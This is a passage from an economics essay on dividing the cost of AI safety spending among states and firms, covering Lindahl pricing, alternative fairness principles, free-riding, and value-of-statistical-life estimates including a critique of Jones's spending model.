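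The four actors might also disagree about what to spend the money on. Kroer and Peters study this problem in a setting where each party brings a sum of money and the group divides the total among several projects. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each party has its own price for each project, and at those prices they all choose the same division. In the simplest case, each party cares about one project that nobody else wants, and each project gets what its supporter brought. More generally, every party does at least as well as it could by spending its own money alone.

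If projects can absorb any amount of money, the Nash rule is an easier way to find this division. It picks the division with the highest product of the parties' satisfaction levels, giving more weight to parties that brought more money. When projects can absorb only limited funding, which is likely in AI safety because some research areas have few trained people, the Nash rule can produce divisions outside the core. Lindahl equilibria remain in the weak core, in which a group leaves only if every member gains. Nobody knew how to compute a Lindahl equilibrium efficiently in such cases until Kroer and Peters found a method. The equilibrium may still leave money unspent if a party's favourite project is full and that party won't pay for anything else.

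*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) uses a similar market for group decisions, but without real money. All members get the same amount of token money, which they spend on chances of getting the outcomes they prefer. In a town split evenly between supporters of project A and project B, the equilibrium gives each project a 50% chance of being chosen.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that the outcomes of this market are exactly the ones they call equitable. An outcome is equitable if it matches the equal division in some simpler bargaining problem that is at least as generous to everyone. In one of their examples, Ann and Bob divide a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake. Ann likes both equally, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. Ann gets the peanut butter cake, but the chocolate one can be divided in several defensible ways. Bob could have all of it, since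 then each has a cake, or they could split it equally, since it is the only cake they both want. Both divisions are equitable in this sense, and so are some in between.

The theorem therefore narrows down what is fair but leaves more than one possible answer. It also depends on everyone having the same budget, and states and firms have very different budgets.

### Other ways to measure benefit

Someone can accept that parties should pay according to benefit and still reject Lindahl's way of measuring benefit. *Understanding Different Approaches to Benefit-Based Taxation* (Scherf and Weinzierl, 2019) compares Lindahl's approach with three later ones. All four give the same efficient amount of the good but divide its cost differently.

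Geoffrey Brennan thought everyone should pay the same price. He argued that a shop doesn't charge people more for oranges because they like oranges, so a government shouldn't charge people more for a public good because they value it. Defenders of Lindahl pricing replied that shoppers can buy different numbers of oranges, while everyone has to have the same amount of a public good.

Hervé Moulin objected that Lindahl pricing considers only the value of the last unit. His own rule treats a certain amount of the good as free for everyone and charges each party the full value it gets from anything above that amount. One attraction is that nobody loses when the good becomes cheaper, whereas somebody can under Lindahl's rule. For instance, if safety testing became cheaper and the budget grew, one state might lose interest in further testing, and another could end up with a much larger share of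 the bill.

James Hines imagined that each party could buy the good privately at a common price. Each party pays an amount that leaves it exactly as well off as it would be in that imaginary market. Applied to the four actors, the rules give these payments, in billions of dollars:

| Rule | State A | State B | State C | Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Brennan | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
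| Moulin | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hines | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Moulin's rule gives the same shares as Lindahl's here because the four benefits all grow in the same pattern as the budget rises. Under Hines's rule, State A pays less than State B or State C, although it values safety the most. In the imaginary market, State A would have bought about $33bn of safety, so the rule compensates it for getting only $20bn. Hines found this kind of result potentially troubling too.

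Small changes in cost shares can make a large difference to how the net gain is divided. In Scherf and Weinzierl's example with two taxpayers, the one who values the public good more pays 64% of the cost under Lindahl's rule and receives 54% of the total net gain. Under Brennan's rule, the same taxpayer pays 50% of the cost and receives 95% of the gain.

For AI safety, Lindahl's measure is easier to apply because it requires only the value of a bit more safety. Moulin's and Hines's measures require the value of much larger changes, which is even harder to find out. But being easier to apply doesn't show that Lindahl's measure is fairer. "Pay according to benefit" isn't a complete rule until someone specifies what to compare the benefit with.

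### Rich and poor parties

Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as on need. Suppose State A and State C have equal populations and face the same danger. State C's stake is smaller only because its income is $900bn a year and State A's is $3,000bn. Under Lindahl pricing, both states then pay a third of one percent of their income. Some people would call this fair, while others would want the richer state to pay a higher percentage.

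The poorer state's low valuation also reduces the size of the budget. The calculation gives the people of State C less than a third of the weight of the people of State A, much as governments tend to put a lower money value on preventing a death where incomes are lower. If both populations counted equally at State A's rate, State C's k would be 10 instead of 3 and the efficient budget would be $27bn instead of $20bn. But State C's bill would also rise to $10bn, which it might sensibly refuse to pay because it has more urgent uses for the money. The larger budget is compatible with a small bill for State C only if someone else pays the difference.

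The problem is worse when the parties also have to choose between projects. If State C mainly worried about AI-designed pathogens and nobody else did, the rule would give that work only the $3bn State C could contribute. With equal token budgets, it would get $5bn.

Wicksell, Lindahl's teacher, saw the difficulty. *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell, 1958), the English version of his 1896 essay, offers less a principle of justice than a method for achieving as much justice as possible in practice. Wicksell thought that taxes could be just only if the distribution of property and income was already just. If it wasn't, he thought society had a duty to correct it without waiting for the owners to agree.

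The standard reply to the wealth objection is that governments can first move money to the poor and then charge everyone according to benefit. A richer State C would probably be willing to pay more for safety, so it would get a larger bill and more say over the budget. This works reasonably well within a country that has a tax system. Between countries, nobody has the authority to make the transfer, and the states that would have to fund it can refuse. So Lindahl shares could be part of a just arrangement, but this reply doesn't justify using them without the transfers.

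Anich and Van Essen suggest building some redistribution into the prices by replacing each party's single price with a schedule that varies with the size of the budget. For example, State C could pay nothing towards the first $10bn and its usual 15 cents on every dollar after that. It would still want a budget of exactly $20bn, because the price of the last dollar hasn't changed, but it would pay $1.5bn instead of $3bn. State A could cover the difference by paying 65 cents on each of the first $10bn and 50 cents after that. The budget stays efficient and all four still agree on it, but it would be hard to get State A to accept the schedule.

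Buchholz and Peters partly answer the charge that Lindahl shares ignore wealth. If two parties have the same preferences and differ only in income, the richer one pays more and still ends up better off. This is close to the ability-to-pay principle, under which the richer should pay more regardless of how much they benefit. The richer party doesn't necessarily pay a higher percentage of its income, though. That depends on how quickly willingness to pay rises with income. The result doesn't apply to State A and State B, because they disagree about the risk.

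### Charging those who fear the risk

Lindahl's rule sets shares without regard to who created the danger, so State A pays half the cost in the example even if it has no AI industry. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates the risk would pay.

To compare the principles, suppose State B has an annual income of $6,000bn and Firm F has $100bn, and that Firm F and developers in State B each create half the risk. Taking ability to pay in its simplest form, in which everyone pays the same percentage of income, the payments in billions of dollars are:

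| Principle | State A | State B | State C | Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit (Lindahl) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ability to pay | 6 | 12 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Polluter pays | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

State B pays least under the benefit principle, mainly because it thinks the danger is small. Under ability to pay, it would owe $12bn and do slightly better alone. Firm F would do much better alone than by paying $10bn. An agreement based on either of these principles would therefore need an authority to enforce it, or parties that accept the principle out of duty.

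The ability-to-pay and benefit principles also come from different ideas of what taxes are for. Scherf and Weinzierl trace modern ability-based taxation to John Stuart Mill and say its central problem is distribution. Under benefit-based taxation, taxes are a way to coordinate people who want to buy something together. Adam Smith combined the two, arguing that people should pay in proportion to the income they enjoy under the state's protection. On Smith's view, a rich country with a lot to lose from an AI catastrophe would pay a lot, whichever idea of taxation one prefers.

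The same principles compete in debates about who should pay for climate change, where the benefit principle can look especially harsh. A low-lying island state that has emitted almost nothing might be willing to give up a large part of its income to stop the sea from rising. Lindahl's rule would charge it accordingly, so it would be paying other countries to stop harming it.

But the polluter-pays principle has its own problems in the climate case. Many of the people who caused the emissions are dead, many didn't know about the harm, and some are poor. Dividing costs by ability to pay avoids these problems, but it can charge a rich country with low emissions more than a poorer one with high emissions.

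AI is an easier case for the polluter-pays principle in some respects. The leading developers are few, still in business and well aware of the warnings. Charging them would also give them a reason to create less risk, while a Lindahl share doesn't rise when a firm becomes more careless. But there is no agreed unit, like tonnes for emissions, to measure a developer's contribution to catastrophic risk. The principle also doesn't determine how much safety to buy. Someone would still have to estimate the benefits to arrive at $20bn, so a government could use Lindahl's method to set the budget and another principle to divide the bill.

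### What developers are entitled to do

Calling a developer a polluter assumes that it had no right to impose the risk, while the calculation with negative shares assumed that it did. This choice of baseline also affects whether the Lindahl outcome is in the core.

In the earlier case where safety work delays Firm F's products, the three states pay $18bn for $16bn of safety, and the firm receives the other $2bn. If the states left the firm out and spent the same $18bn themselves, they would get $18bn of safety. All three would be better off, so the Lindahl outcome is not in the core. The usual proof that a Lindahl outcome is in the core doesn't apply here because it requires that no price be negative. Firm F's price is minus 12.5 cents, so the states together pay $1.125 for each dollar of safety, which would cost them $1 without the firm.

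The states can do this only if they are allowed to slow the firm down without its consent. In *An economic approach to social choice*, Bergstrom and Rader study groups that can harm outsiders. They use a version of the core in which a group that leaves must allow for the worst the others could do, and give an example in which no Lindahl outcome is in it. They also show that Lindahl outcomes must be in this core if groups' power to do harm is suitably limited. If Firm F has a right to develop at full speed, the states may not delay it without compensation, and their reason to break away disappears. If it has no such right, paying it looks more like giving in to a threat.

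Efficiency can't determine which baseline is correct. In this example, the efficient budget is $16bn under either one, because no party's willingness to pay depends on how much money it has. If the firm has the right to impose the risk, it receives $2bn. If the others have the right to be free of the risk, the firm could have to pay the whole $16bn, and perhaps compensation for any remaining risk, which would leave it at least $18bn worse off than under the first baseline.

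*Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* shows why it is difficult to start from a baseline where everyone is free of risk and use Lindahl's method to divide up the remaining harm. A group can leave and buy some of a public good for itself, but a public bad harms everyone at once, so a group can't take away its portion of the harm and deal with it privately. Whatever the group chooses also affects people outside it, so the ordinary definition of the core makes no sense.

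The paper presents two replacements. The first lets a group propose an alternative only if the group takes account of how much that alternative would harm outsiders, but it can give one party its worst possible outcome with certainty. The second assumes outsiders will respond with whatever is worst for the group. It guarantees every party a modest level of protection but is weaker than the usual core in some familiar cases.

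The stricter definition of Lindahl equilibrium in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* avoids the inefficient outcomes of the earlier one, but it can be very unfair. Suppose a group of states can choose by lottery between two ways to deploy an AI system, one that endangers nine states and one that endangers a single different state. Most people would want the option that endangers nine states to have a low probability. In the equilibrium that exposes every state to some risk, its probability is 90%, because each state has to take on an equal quota of harm and the nine states together hold nine of the ten quotas. As the paper points out, a group of states endangered by the same option gets weaker as it grows.

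These equilibria do behave well when, for every party, there is some option that harms that party alone. Chores meet this condition because one person can do all of them, but a global AI catastrophe does not because its harm cannot be confined to one party.

The paper's solution is to turn the harms back into benefits. It measures how much better each option is for a party than that party's worst option, and then applies the Nash rule. In the example with ten states, the option that endangers nine of them then has a probability of only 10%. This is much more sensible, but it treats each party's worst case as the starting point, which someone who claims a right to be free of the risk would hardly accept. The results also concern choices between harms when no money changes hands. Developers could pay the people they endanger, so the results are a warning about one method rather than an argument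 against making developers pay.

Other baselines fall in between, such as that of negligence law, which broadly lets people impose the risks that remain after they have taken reasonable care. If reasonable care in the original $20bn example meant $4bn of safety work, Firm F would pay for that plus its Lindahl share of the rest, or $5.6bn in total. If it meant $10bn of work, the firm would pay $11bn. The firm would accept the lower standard rather than act alone, but a government would have to impose the higher one.

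## Whether states and firms would gain by joining

A state deciding whether to join a Lindahl agreement will compare it with what would happen otherwise. An efficient budget can still leave some parties worse off than the voluntary outcome. In the four-actor example, moving from the voluntary $10bn, all paid by State A, to the Lindahl budget of $20bn leaves three of the four worse off. The changes, in billions of dollars, are:

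| Actor | Extra benefit | Extra payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 6.93 | 0 | +6.93 |
| State B | 3.47 | 5 | −1.53 |
| State C | 2.08 | 3 | −0.92 |
| Firm F | 1.39 | 2 | −0.61 |
| Total | 13.86 | 10 | +3.86 |

State B, State C and Firm F would each pay more for the second $10bn than it is worth to them. Their losses total $3.07bn, so State A could compensate them in full and still gain $3.86bn.

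### When free-riders lose

With this formula, each actor's Lindahl payment equals its own k, and raising the budget from G₁ to G₂ is worth k × ln(G₂/G₁) to it. The k cancels, so a free-rider gains only if ln(G₂/G₁) is greater than 1, meaning the budget grows by a factor of more than e (about 2.7). Free-riders therefore all gain or all lose together. If two more states like State B joined, the Lindahl budget would be $30bn, three times the voluntary one, and State B would have a net gain of about $0.5bn.

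This result depends heavily on the logarithm. Under the more believable formula, where each $1bn removes a tenth of the remaining risk, State A would spend only about $0.5bn on its own, so the others would have very little to free-ride on. All four would then gain from moving to the Lindahl budget of about $7bn, State A by $1.7bn, State B by $0.6bn, State C by $0.4bn and Firm F by $0.2bn. Whether anyone loses depends largely on how much safety the parties would get without an agreement, and for AI nobody knows that with any confidence.

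Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, prove more generally that a party that already contributes voluntarily is sure to gain if its Lindahl share is no higher than its share of the voluntary total. At its Lindahl price, the party could have the old amount for no more than it used to pay, but it prefers the Lindahl amount. State A meets the condition because its share falls from 100 to 50 percent. If a party's share rises, the larger supply helps it but the higher share hurts it, so it could gain or lose overall.

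The main example has two countries with the same preferences but different incomes. Each country's welfare is its private consumption multiplied by the amount of the public good. As long as neither country has more than two-thirds of their combined income Y, both contribute voluntarily and end up with the same welfare, Y²/9, because the richer country contributes more. Economists call this the exploitation of the rich by the poor. Under Lindahl pricing, each country spends half its income y on the public good, and its welfare is yY/4. That is more than Y²/9 only if y is more than 4/9 of Y, so both countries gain only when each has between 4/9 and 5/9 of the total. By this measure, a country with 40% of the income would lose a tenth of its welfare.

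A strong preference for the public good has a similar effect to high income. A country that cares a lot about the good does too much of the work voluntarily, even if its income is moderate, and gains when others take on a share. A country that cares less is more likely to need a payment before it agrees.

Losses become less likely as the number of countries grows. Buchholz and colleagues show that voluntary supply levels off as the group expands, while Lindahl supply keeps rising, so the extra supply eventually outweighs any increase in a country's share. With the welfare formula above, three copies of any starting group are enough for every country to gain. This result assumes that the income distribution stays the same as the group grows. If incomes are unequal enough, only one country may gain, no matter how many take part.

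For climate change, Groot and Swart estimate in *From Nash to Lindahl in Climate Change Policy* that all regions and almost all countries would prefer the Lindahl outcome to the voluntary one. But Buchholz and Rübbelke show in *Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality* that when incomes are unequal, the voluntary outcome can supply more of the good than the Lindahl one. In that case, a poor country that was free-riding would have little reason to join.

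### Why the core gives a different answer

These losses are consistent with the proof that Lindahl outcomes are in the core, because the core doesn't account for what a party can gain by free-riding. State B's net benefit is 9.98 under the Lindahl shares. If it had to supply all its own safety, it would spend $5bn and its net benefit would be only 3.05. But if State B refuses to join and State A goes on spending $10bn, State B's net benefit is 11.51.

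State B might do better still if the other three went ahead with a smaller agreement. They would spend $15bn without it. If State B joined, the budget would rise to $20bn, an increase worth $1.4bn to State B, but it would pay $5bn. Using the same kind of formula as the four-actor example, Saijo and Yamato (2008) prove in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* that at least one party would always rather stay out in this situation.

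Even State A would rather stay out if it could count on the other three to spend $10bn without it. Joining would be worthwhile only if an actor's k were at least 1.7 times the sum of the others' ks. Under the more believable formula, all four actors gain compared with having no agreement, but State B, State C and Firm F would each still do better by letting the others go ahead without them.

Larger numbers make this problem worse, although they helped in the comparison by Buchholz and colleagues. With many members, an agreement is far better than no agreement, but the absence of any one member makes little difference. A party's decision therefore depends on what it expects the others to do if it stays out. Saijo and Yamato calculate that in a group of ten identical parties, each is sure to want to join only if it expects at least six of the other nine to drop out if it stays out. In a group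 of 100, the threshold is 63 of the other 99.

A partial agreement can also make a full one harder to reach. Chander (1998), in *International Treaties on Global Pollution*, gives an example with three identical countries. Each has a payoff of −1/4 without an agreement and 1/12 under a worldwide treaty, so all three would sign. But if two of them make a deal first, the third gets 1/8 by staying out and no longer wants the treaty. The first two do better than with no deal but worse than under the treaty. This is a reason for a few willing states not to start alone on AI safety, though if they wait for everyone, they may end up with no agreement.

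### Compensation from State A

The most direct solution is for State A to pay the others slightly more than they would lose by joining. This would bring State A's total spending to just over $13bn. It may be hard to defend at home, because half of the compensation would go to State B, which is richer than State A and has far more at stake.

Economists often assume that parties who can bargain freely will find a deal like this, an idea called the Coase theorem. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that parties must first decide whether to bargain at all, and each may stay out hoping to benefit from what the others agree. In their model the result can be anything from very inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient result no longer holds if bargaining has even a very small cost. When Hong and Lim (2016) tested this in an experiment,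 groups fell short of full efficiency but did better than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially when there were more players.

Compensation can also be built into the shares. Chen and Zeckhauser, in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, give an example of two nations, one with four times the other's population. When contributions are voluntary, the large nation contributes sixteen times as much as the small one, and the small nation's payoff is 0.347. Under Lindahl pricing the small nation's payoff is only 0.070, so it can credibly refuse to join. Chen and Zeckhauser propose that both nations keep making their voluntary contributions and that Lindahl pricing apply only to contributions beyond those. The small nation's payoff then rises to 0.432, and the large nation also gains.

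In the four-actor example, State A would go on paying for the first $10bn, and all four would split the second $10bn in the usual proportions. The payments in billions of dollars would be:

| Arrangement | State A | State B | State C | Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outcome | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lindahl shares | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lindahl shares, losses fully compensated | 13.07 | 3.47 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
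| Lindahl shares on the increase only | 15 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Under the last arrangement, State A gains $1.9bn, State B $1bn, State C $0.6bn and Firm F $0.4bn. All four still want a budget of $20bn, as they do under the price schedules that Anich and Van Essen suggest. But State A pays 75% of the total instead of 50%, so the overall burden no longer follows Lindahl's rule.

Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reach essentially the same division by redefining the core. They assume that when a group breaks away, everyone outside it acts separately instead of supplying nothing. Under that assumption, no group can do better by breaking away. Nishimura (2025), in *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods*, compares the two approaches in a climate model with rich northern and poor southern countries. The Chander-Tulkens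 division leaves every country better off than it would be without an agreement, while the Lindahl outcome may not.

The drawback is that the voluntary outcome becomes the starting point for what each party owes. State A pays more and State B pays less because only State A was already paying. A state that expected such an agreement would have a reason to cut its safety spending first.

### All-or-nothing rules and conditional pledges

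Even with the adjusted shares, countries are still tempted to stay out while others go ahead. Chen and Zeckhauser address this with a rule that cancels the whole agreement if any country refuses to join, so every country does best by joining. Chander gives the real example of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which can come into force only if all current and potential nuclear powers accept it. It opened for signature in 1996 and had still not come into force nearly thirty years later.

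Such a rule also requires the parties to carry out a threat that would hurt them. If State B refused to join, the other three could still gain from a $15bn agreement among themselves. State B would then be about $2bn better off than under the voluntary outcome, compared with $1bn if it joined on the adjusted terms. So if State B doubts that the others would forgo that agreement, it should refuse.

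Conditional commitments let each party say in advance what it will do if others do their part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a conditional commitment is enough to overcome this dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. But conditional commitments are harder to make, probably because they bind a party to more complicated behaviour.

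*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a formal mechanism in which each country submits a schedule showing how much it will do for any given level of effort by the others. A fixed procedure then finds the largest combination of actions that all the schedules allow, and those actions become binding. The schedules can cover almost anything, including money, tariffs and technology transfer, so a state could offer computing power or testing staff for AI safety instead of cash. The equilibria are efficient, and no country loses by taking part.

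For that reason, the procedure wouldn't produce ordinary Lindahl shares in the four-actor example. State B would lose $1.5bn by paying its full $5bn share, even if everyone else kept their promises, so it would have no reason to offer that much. It might offer $2.5bn on condition that State A paid $15bn. Under the more believable formula, where all four actors gain from the Lindahl outcome, conditional pledges could support the Lindahl shares unchanged.

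### Penalties and exclusion

Penalties for staying out can sustain the Lindahl shares even when some parties lose by joining. If the other three would go ahead without them, staying out must cost State B at least $3.6bn, State C at least $2.5bn and Firm F at least $1.8bn. Members could impose these costs by restricting outsiders' access to advanced chips, computing power or members' markets.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar for the climate, a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon tax and put tariffs on countries that stayed out. Chen and Zeckhauser mention that the tariffs could provoke retaliation and conflict with trade agreements, and argue that Nordhaus underestimates the bargaining power of countries with little interest in the good. Lindahl also wanted shares that people would freely accept, but with penalties State B would be paying to keep its access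 to chips. A defender of penalties could reply that State B was never entitled to have State A protect it for free.

A government can charge firms in its own country without every firm's consent. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2024) models a vote on a public good in which a proposal needs the support of only some of the people who will pay for it, so the proposer can leave the others worse off than they would be without the proposal. Firm F's home state could likewise charge the firm $2bn by law, but no legislature has that power over State B.

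Members could also keep some of the benefits to themselves, for example by sharing test results and security tools only with each other. Even then, some parties may not join at the start. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which parties profit by letting others pay to create the good and then negotiating for access to it. Withholding safety tools would also make accidents at outside developers more likely, and those accidents could harm members too.

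## Putting a money value on AI safety

The four-actor example uses invented numbers for both parts of each k, the perceived risk and the stake. To estimate a real stake, a government has to put a money value on the lives a catastrophe would end. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, the value governments place on preventing one expected death. At $10m per death, State A's stake of $100bn corresponds to 10,000 deaths.

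The value of preventing a death is estimated from what people will pay for small cuts in risk. *Building a Set of Internationally Comparable Value of Statistical Life Studies* describes a survey in three Chinese cities. People would pay an average of about $307, in 2016 dollars, to cut their chance of dying that year by 5 in 10,000. Ten thousand people would together pay about $3.07m to prevent five expected deaths, or roughly $615,000 per death. Other studies infer the value from behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

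Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary widely, even for a single country. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2m for 2025. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives $8.5m for the United States. The main OECD report, *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, draws on about 2,400 estimates made since 2009 and gives about $1m for low- and middle-income countries.

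### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the value of a statistical life to work out how much a country should spend on AI safety. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

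In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety. After about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and safety spending lowers the chance that it does. The person should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would do as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula, where s is the fraction of income that goes to safety:

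s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of current consumption. For a rough answer, Jones assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that a life is worth $10m, or about 180 years of average US consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

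The baseline assumptions of the full model are that the risk is 1% without any spending, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That spending is far above 1.8% of GDP mainly because safety spending works much better in the full model. At the optimum, increasing spending by 1% cuts the risk by about 0.28% of its level.

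Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It is 20.2% if a life is valued at $15m. More effective spending can also lower the optimum, because a country then needs to spend less. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimum is 12.5%.

In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. This happens if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if safety spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, but the optimum was zero in a third of the runs.

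### A problem with the units

These results seem to contain a mix-up between one year's income and ten years' income. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would remove only two-thirds of that risk and cost 158% of one year's GDP, which is several times the benefit.

The error comes from measuring the value of life in years of consumption while treating the whole ten-year period as if it cost one year's consumption. With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline case is zero, because even the first dollar would yield only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending a year's GDP would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth about 30 cents per dollar spent.

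Correcting the units is the same as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's percentages still hold if the risk is ten times higher. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year would be right for a country facing a 10% risk, and 8.3% for one facing a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The rough figure of 1.8% of GDP is correct as a one-off payment, but spread over ten years, it comes to about 0.18% a year.

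The chapter that Jones published later in 2025 concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. That now looks too strong for a risk of 1%. Jones made a more defensible claim in slides presented in August 2025, which describe spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100bn a year, as straightforward to justify. The United States would spend $1tn over ten years. If each life is valued at $10m, this would pay for itself if it cut the probability of everyone in the country dying by 0.03 percentage points.

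Nobody knows how effective spending on AI safety would be. Jones's figures for effectiveness are assumptions, and the simulations treat almost every value from useless to nearly perfect as equally likely. The first few billion dollars may also do far more good than a formula based on a whole year's GDP implies.

### Shares for four large economies

Jones models one representative person, so there is nobody to free-ride on and no bill to divide. In a published comment, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, suggests extending the model to national governments, each spending on behalf of its own citizens in proportion to GDP. Lindahl shares require each government's marginal benefit instead. If everyone faces the same risk, the benefit to a state from another $1bn of safety spending is:

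population × value of a statistical life × cut in risk

As in the four-actor example, the common cut in risk cancels out of the shares, which leaves only population and the value of life.

Few studies measure the value of life in poorer countries, so economists usually estimate it by scaling a richer country's value by income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the World Health Organization, starts from the US value and assumes that a country with half the US income per person has half the value of life. The OECD recommends the same kind of scaling. The table applies this scaling to rounded figures for 2026, starting from the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2m. Its figure for India's income per person is close to the International Monetary Fund forecast of $2,812 reported by Scroll.in (2026).

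| | Population (millions) | Income per person ($) | Value of life ($m) | Share, value of life depends on income | Share, one value for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 94,000 | 14.2 | 40% | 9% |
| European Union | 450 | 50,000 | 7.6 | 28% | 12% |
| China | 1,400 | 15,000 | 2.3 | 26% | 38% |
| India | 1,480 | 2,800 | 0.4 | 5% | 40% |

With income-dependent values, each state's stake is about 150 times its national income, so its Lindahl share equals its share of combined income. The benefit principle and a flat percentage of income then lead to the same bill. They led to different bills in the four-actor example partly because the actors disagreed about the risk.

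With a single value of life, the shares follow population instead. On a $20bn budget, India's bill would rise from about $1bn to $8bn, and the US bill would fall from $8bn to less than $2bn. As with State C, counting all lives equally is costly for the poorer country. India would pay about 34 times as large a share of its income as the US would. This also wouldn't be a Lindahl outcome, because India would want a much smaller budget at that price. The OECD allows a single value for some policies that affect several countries, such as climate policy, but recommends national values by default.

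The income-dependent shares are also uncertain. Pega and colleagues test a steeper relationship for middle-income countries, in which 10% less income lowers the value of life by about 12%. The US share would then be 45%, China's 20% and India's 3%. The OECD estimates the value of life in the EU at $8.4m, almost the same as in the United States despite much lower incomes. With the OECD's values, the EU would pay about 30% more than the United States instead of about 30% less.

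China's share is especially hard to estimate. In the table, China's value is 16% of the American one, but the survey in three Chinese cities found a value only about 6% of the official US value for 2016. Using 6% would lower China's share from 26% to about 12%. Within those cities, people with twice the income would pay only 15% to 19% more for the same cut in risk, so income may be a poor guide to what a particular population would pay.

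Exchange rates can also cause a large error. Pega and colleagues measure income by what it can buy at local prices, which makes poorer countries look richer. Their averages for countries at similar income levels would put India's share at about 14%. But India would pay into a joint budget in ordinary dollars, and converting its valuation into those dollars brings its share back to about 5%.

Adding up the states' benefits also changes whether safety is worth buying. In Jones's baseline with corrected units, the first dollar of spending is worth 42 cents to Americans. If they receive 40% of the four economies' combined benefit, that dollar is worth about $1.05 to all four together. A joint programme could therefore be worthwhile even if no government would start its own.

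### What governments have paid to avoid extinction

Governments may value preventing extinction less than the sum of individual lives would suggest. To test this, Chevalier looks at asteroid defence, which protects people in every country. The United States began serious work on deflecting asteroids in 2015 and changed the path of a harmless one in 2022.

Chevalier estimates, generously, that asteroid defence work cost $3bn and cut the ten-year risk of an impact wiping out the US population by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75m each, a tenth of the value Jones uses for lives ten years from now. This cost per death is a rough estimate, and it would be higher if further reductions in risk cost more than the first ones. Lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought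 NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

European spending per person on asteroid defence is about half the American level, and so are typical European values of life in the studies Chevalier cites. Europe and the US therefore seem to underspend to a similar degree. If they also did so on AI safety, their joint budget would shrink, but the split between them would hardly change. Other countries spend very little on asteroid defence, which could mean that they care less or that they are free-riding. It is impossible to tell which from the spending figures alone.

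The value of a statistical life may also be the wrong measure. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. He also lists possible catastrophes that wouldn't kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or a concentration of political power. Measuring a state's stake only in deaths leaves these out, and states could rank them very differently.

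### What developers stand to lose

A firm's stake is what its owners would lose, since the firm itself has no life to lose. For an AI developer, this is mostly the value of its shares, which depends on expected profits. An accident could reduce that value if the firm had to pay damages, lost customers or lost its regulator's permission to operate.

Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at their investment, since they don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose Firm F is worth $100bn and owes $10m for each death it causes. An accident that killed 10,000 people would wipe out the firm. One that killed a million would do $10tn of harm, but the shareholders would still lose only $100bn, or one cent for every dollar of harm. Firm F therefore has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. Owners can also lose far more than the victims, for example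 if a regulator closes the firm after a minor accident.

A government could make developers bear more of the risk through a tax or through liability. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability is more suitable. A tax would require a measure of each developer's contribution to the risk, and no such measure exists for AI, whereas actual harm may be traceable to a particular system and its developer. But liability can't make a firm bear more than it can pay, and it couldn't be enforced after human extinction. Compulsory insurance could raise the limit for smaller disasters.

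### Counting the same people twice

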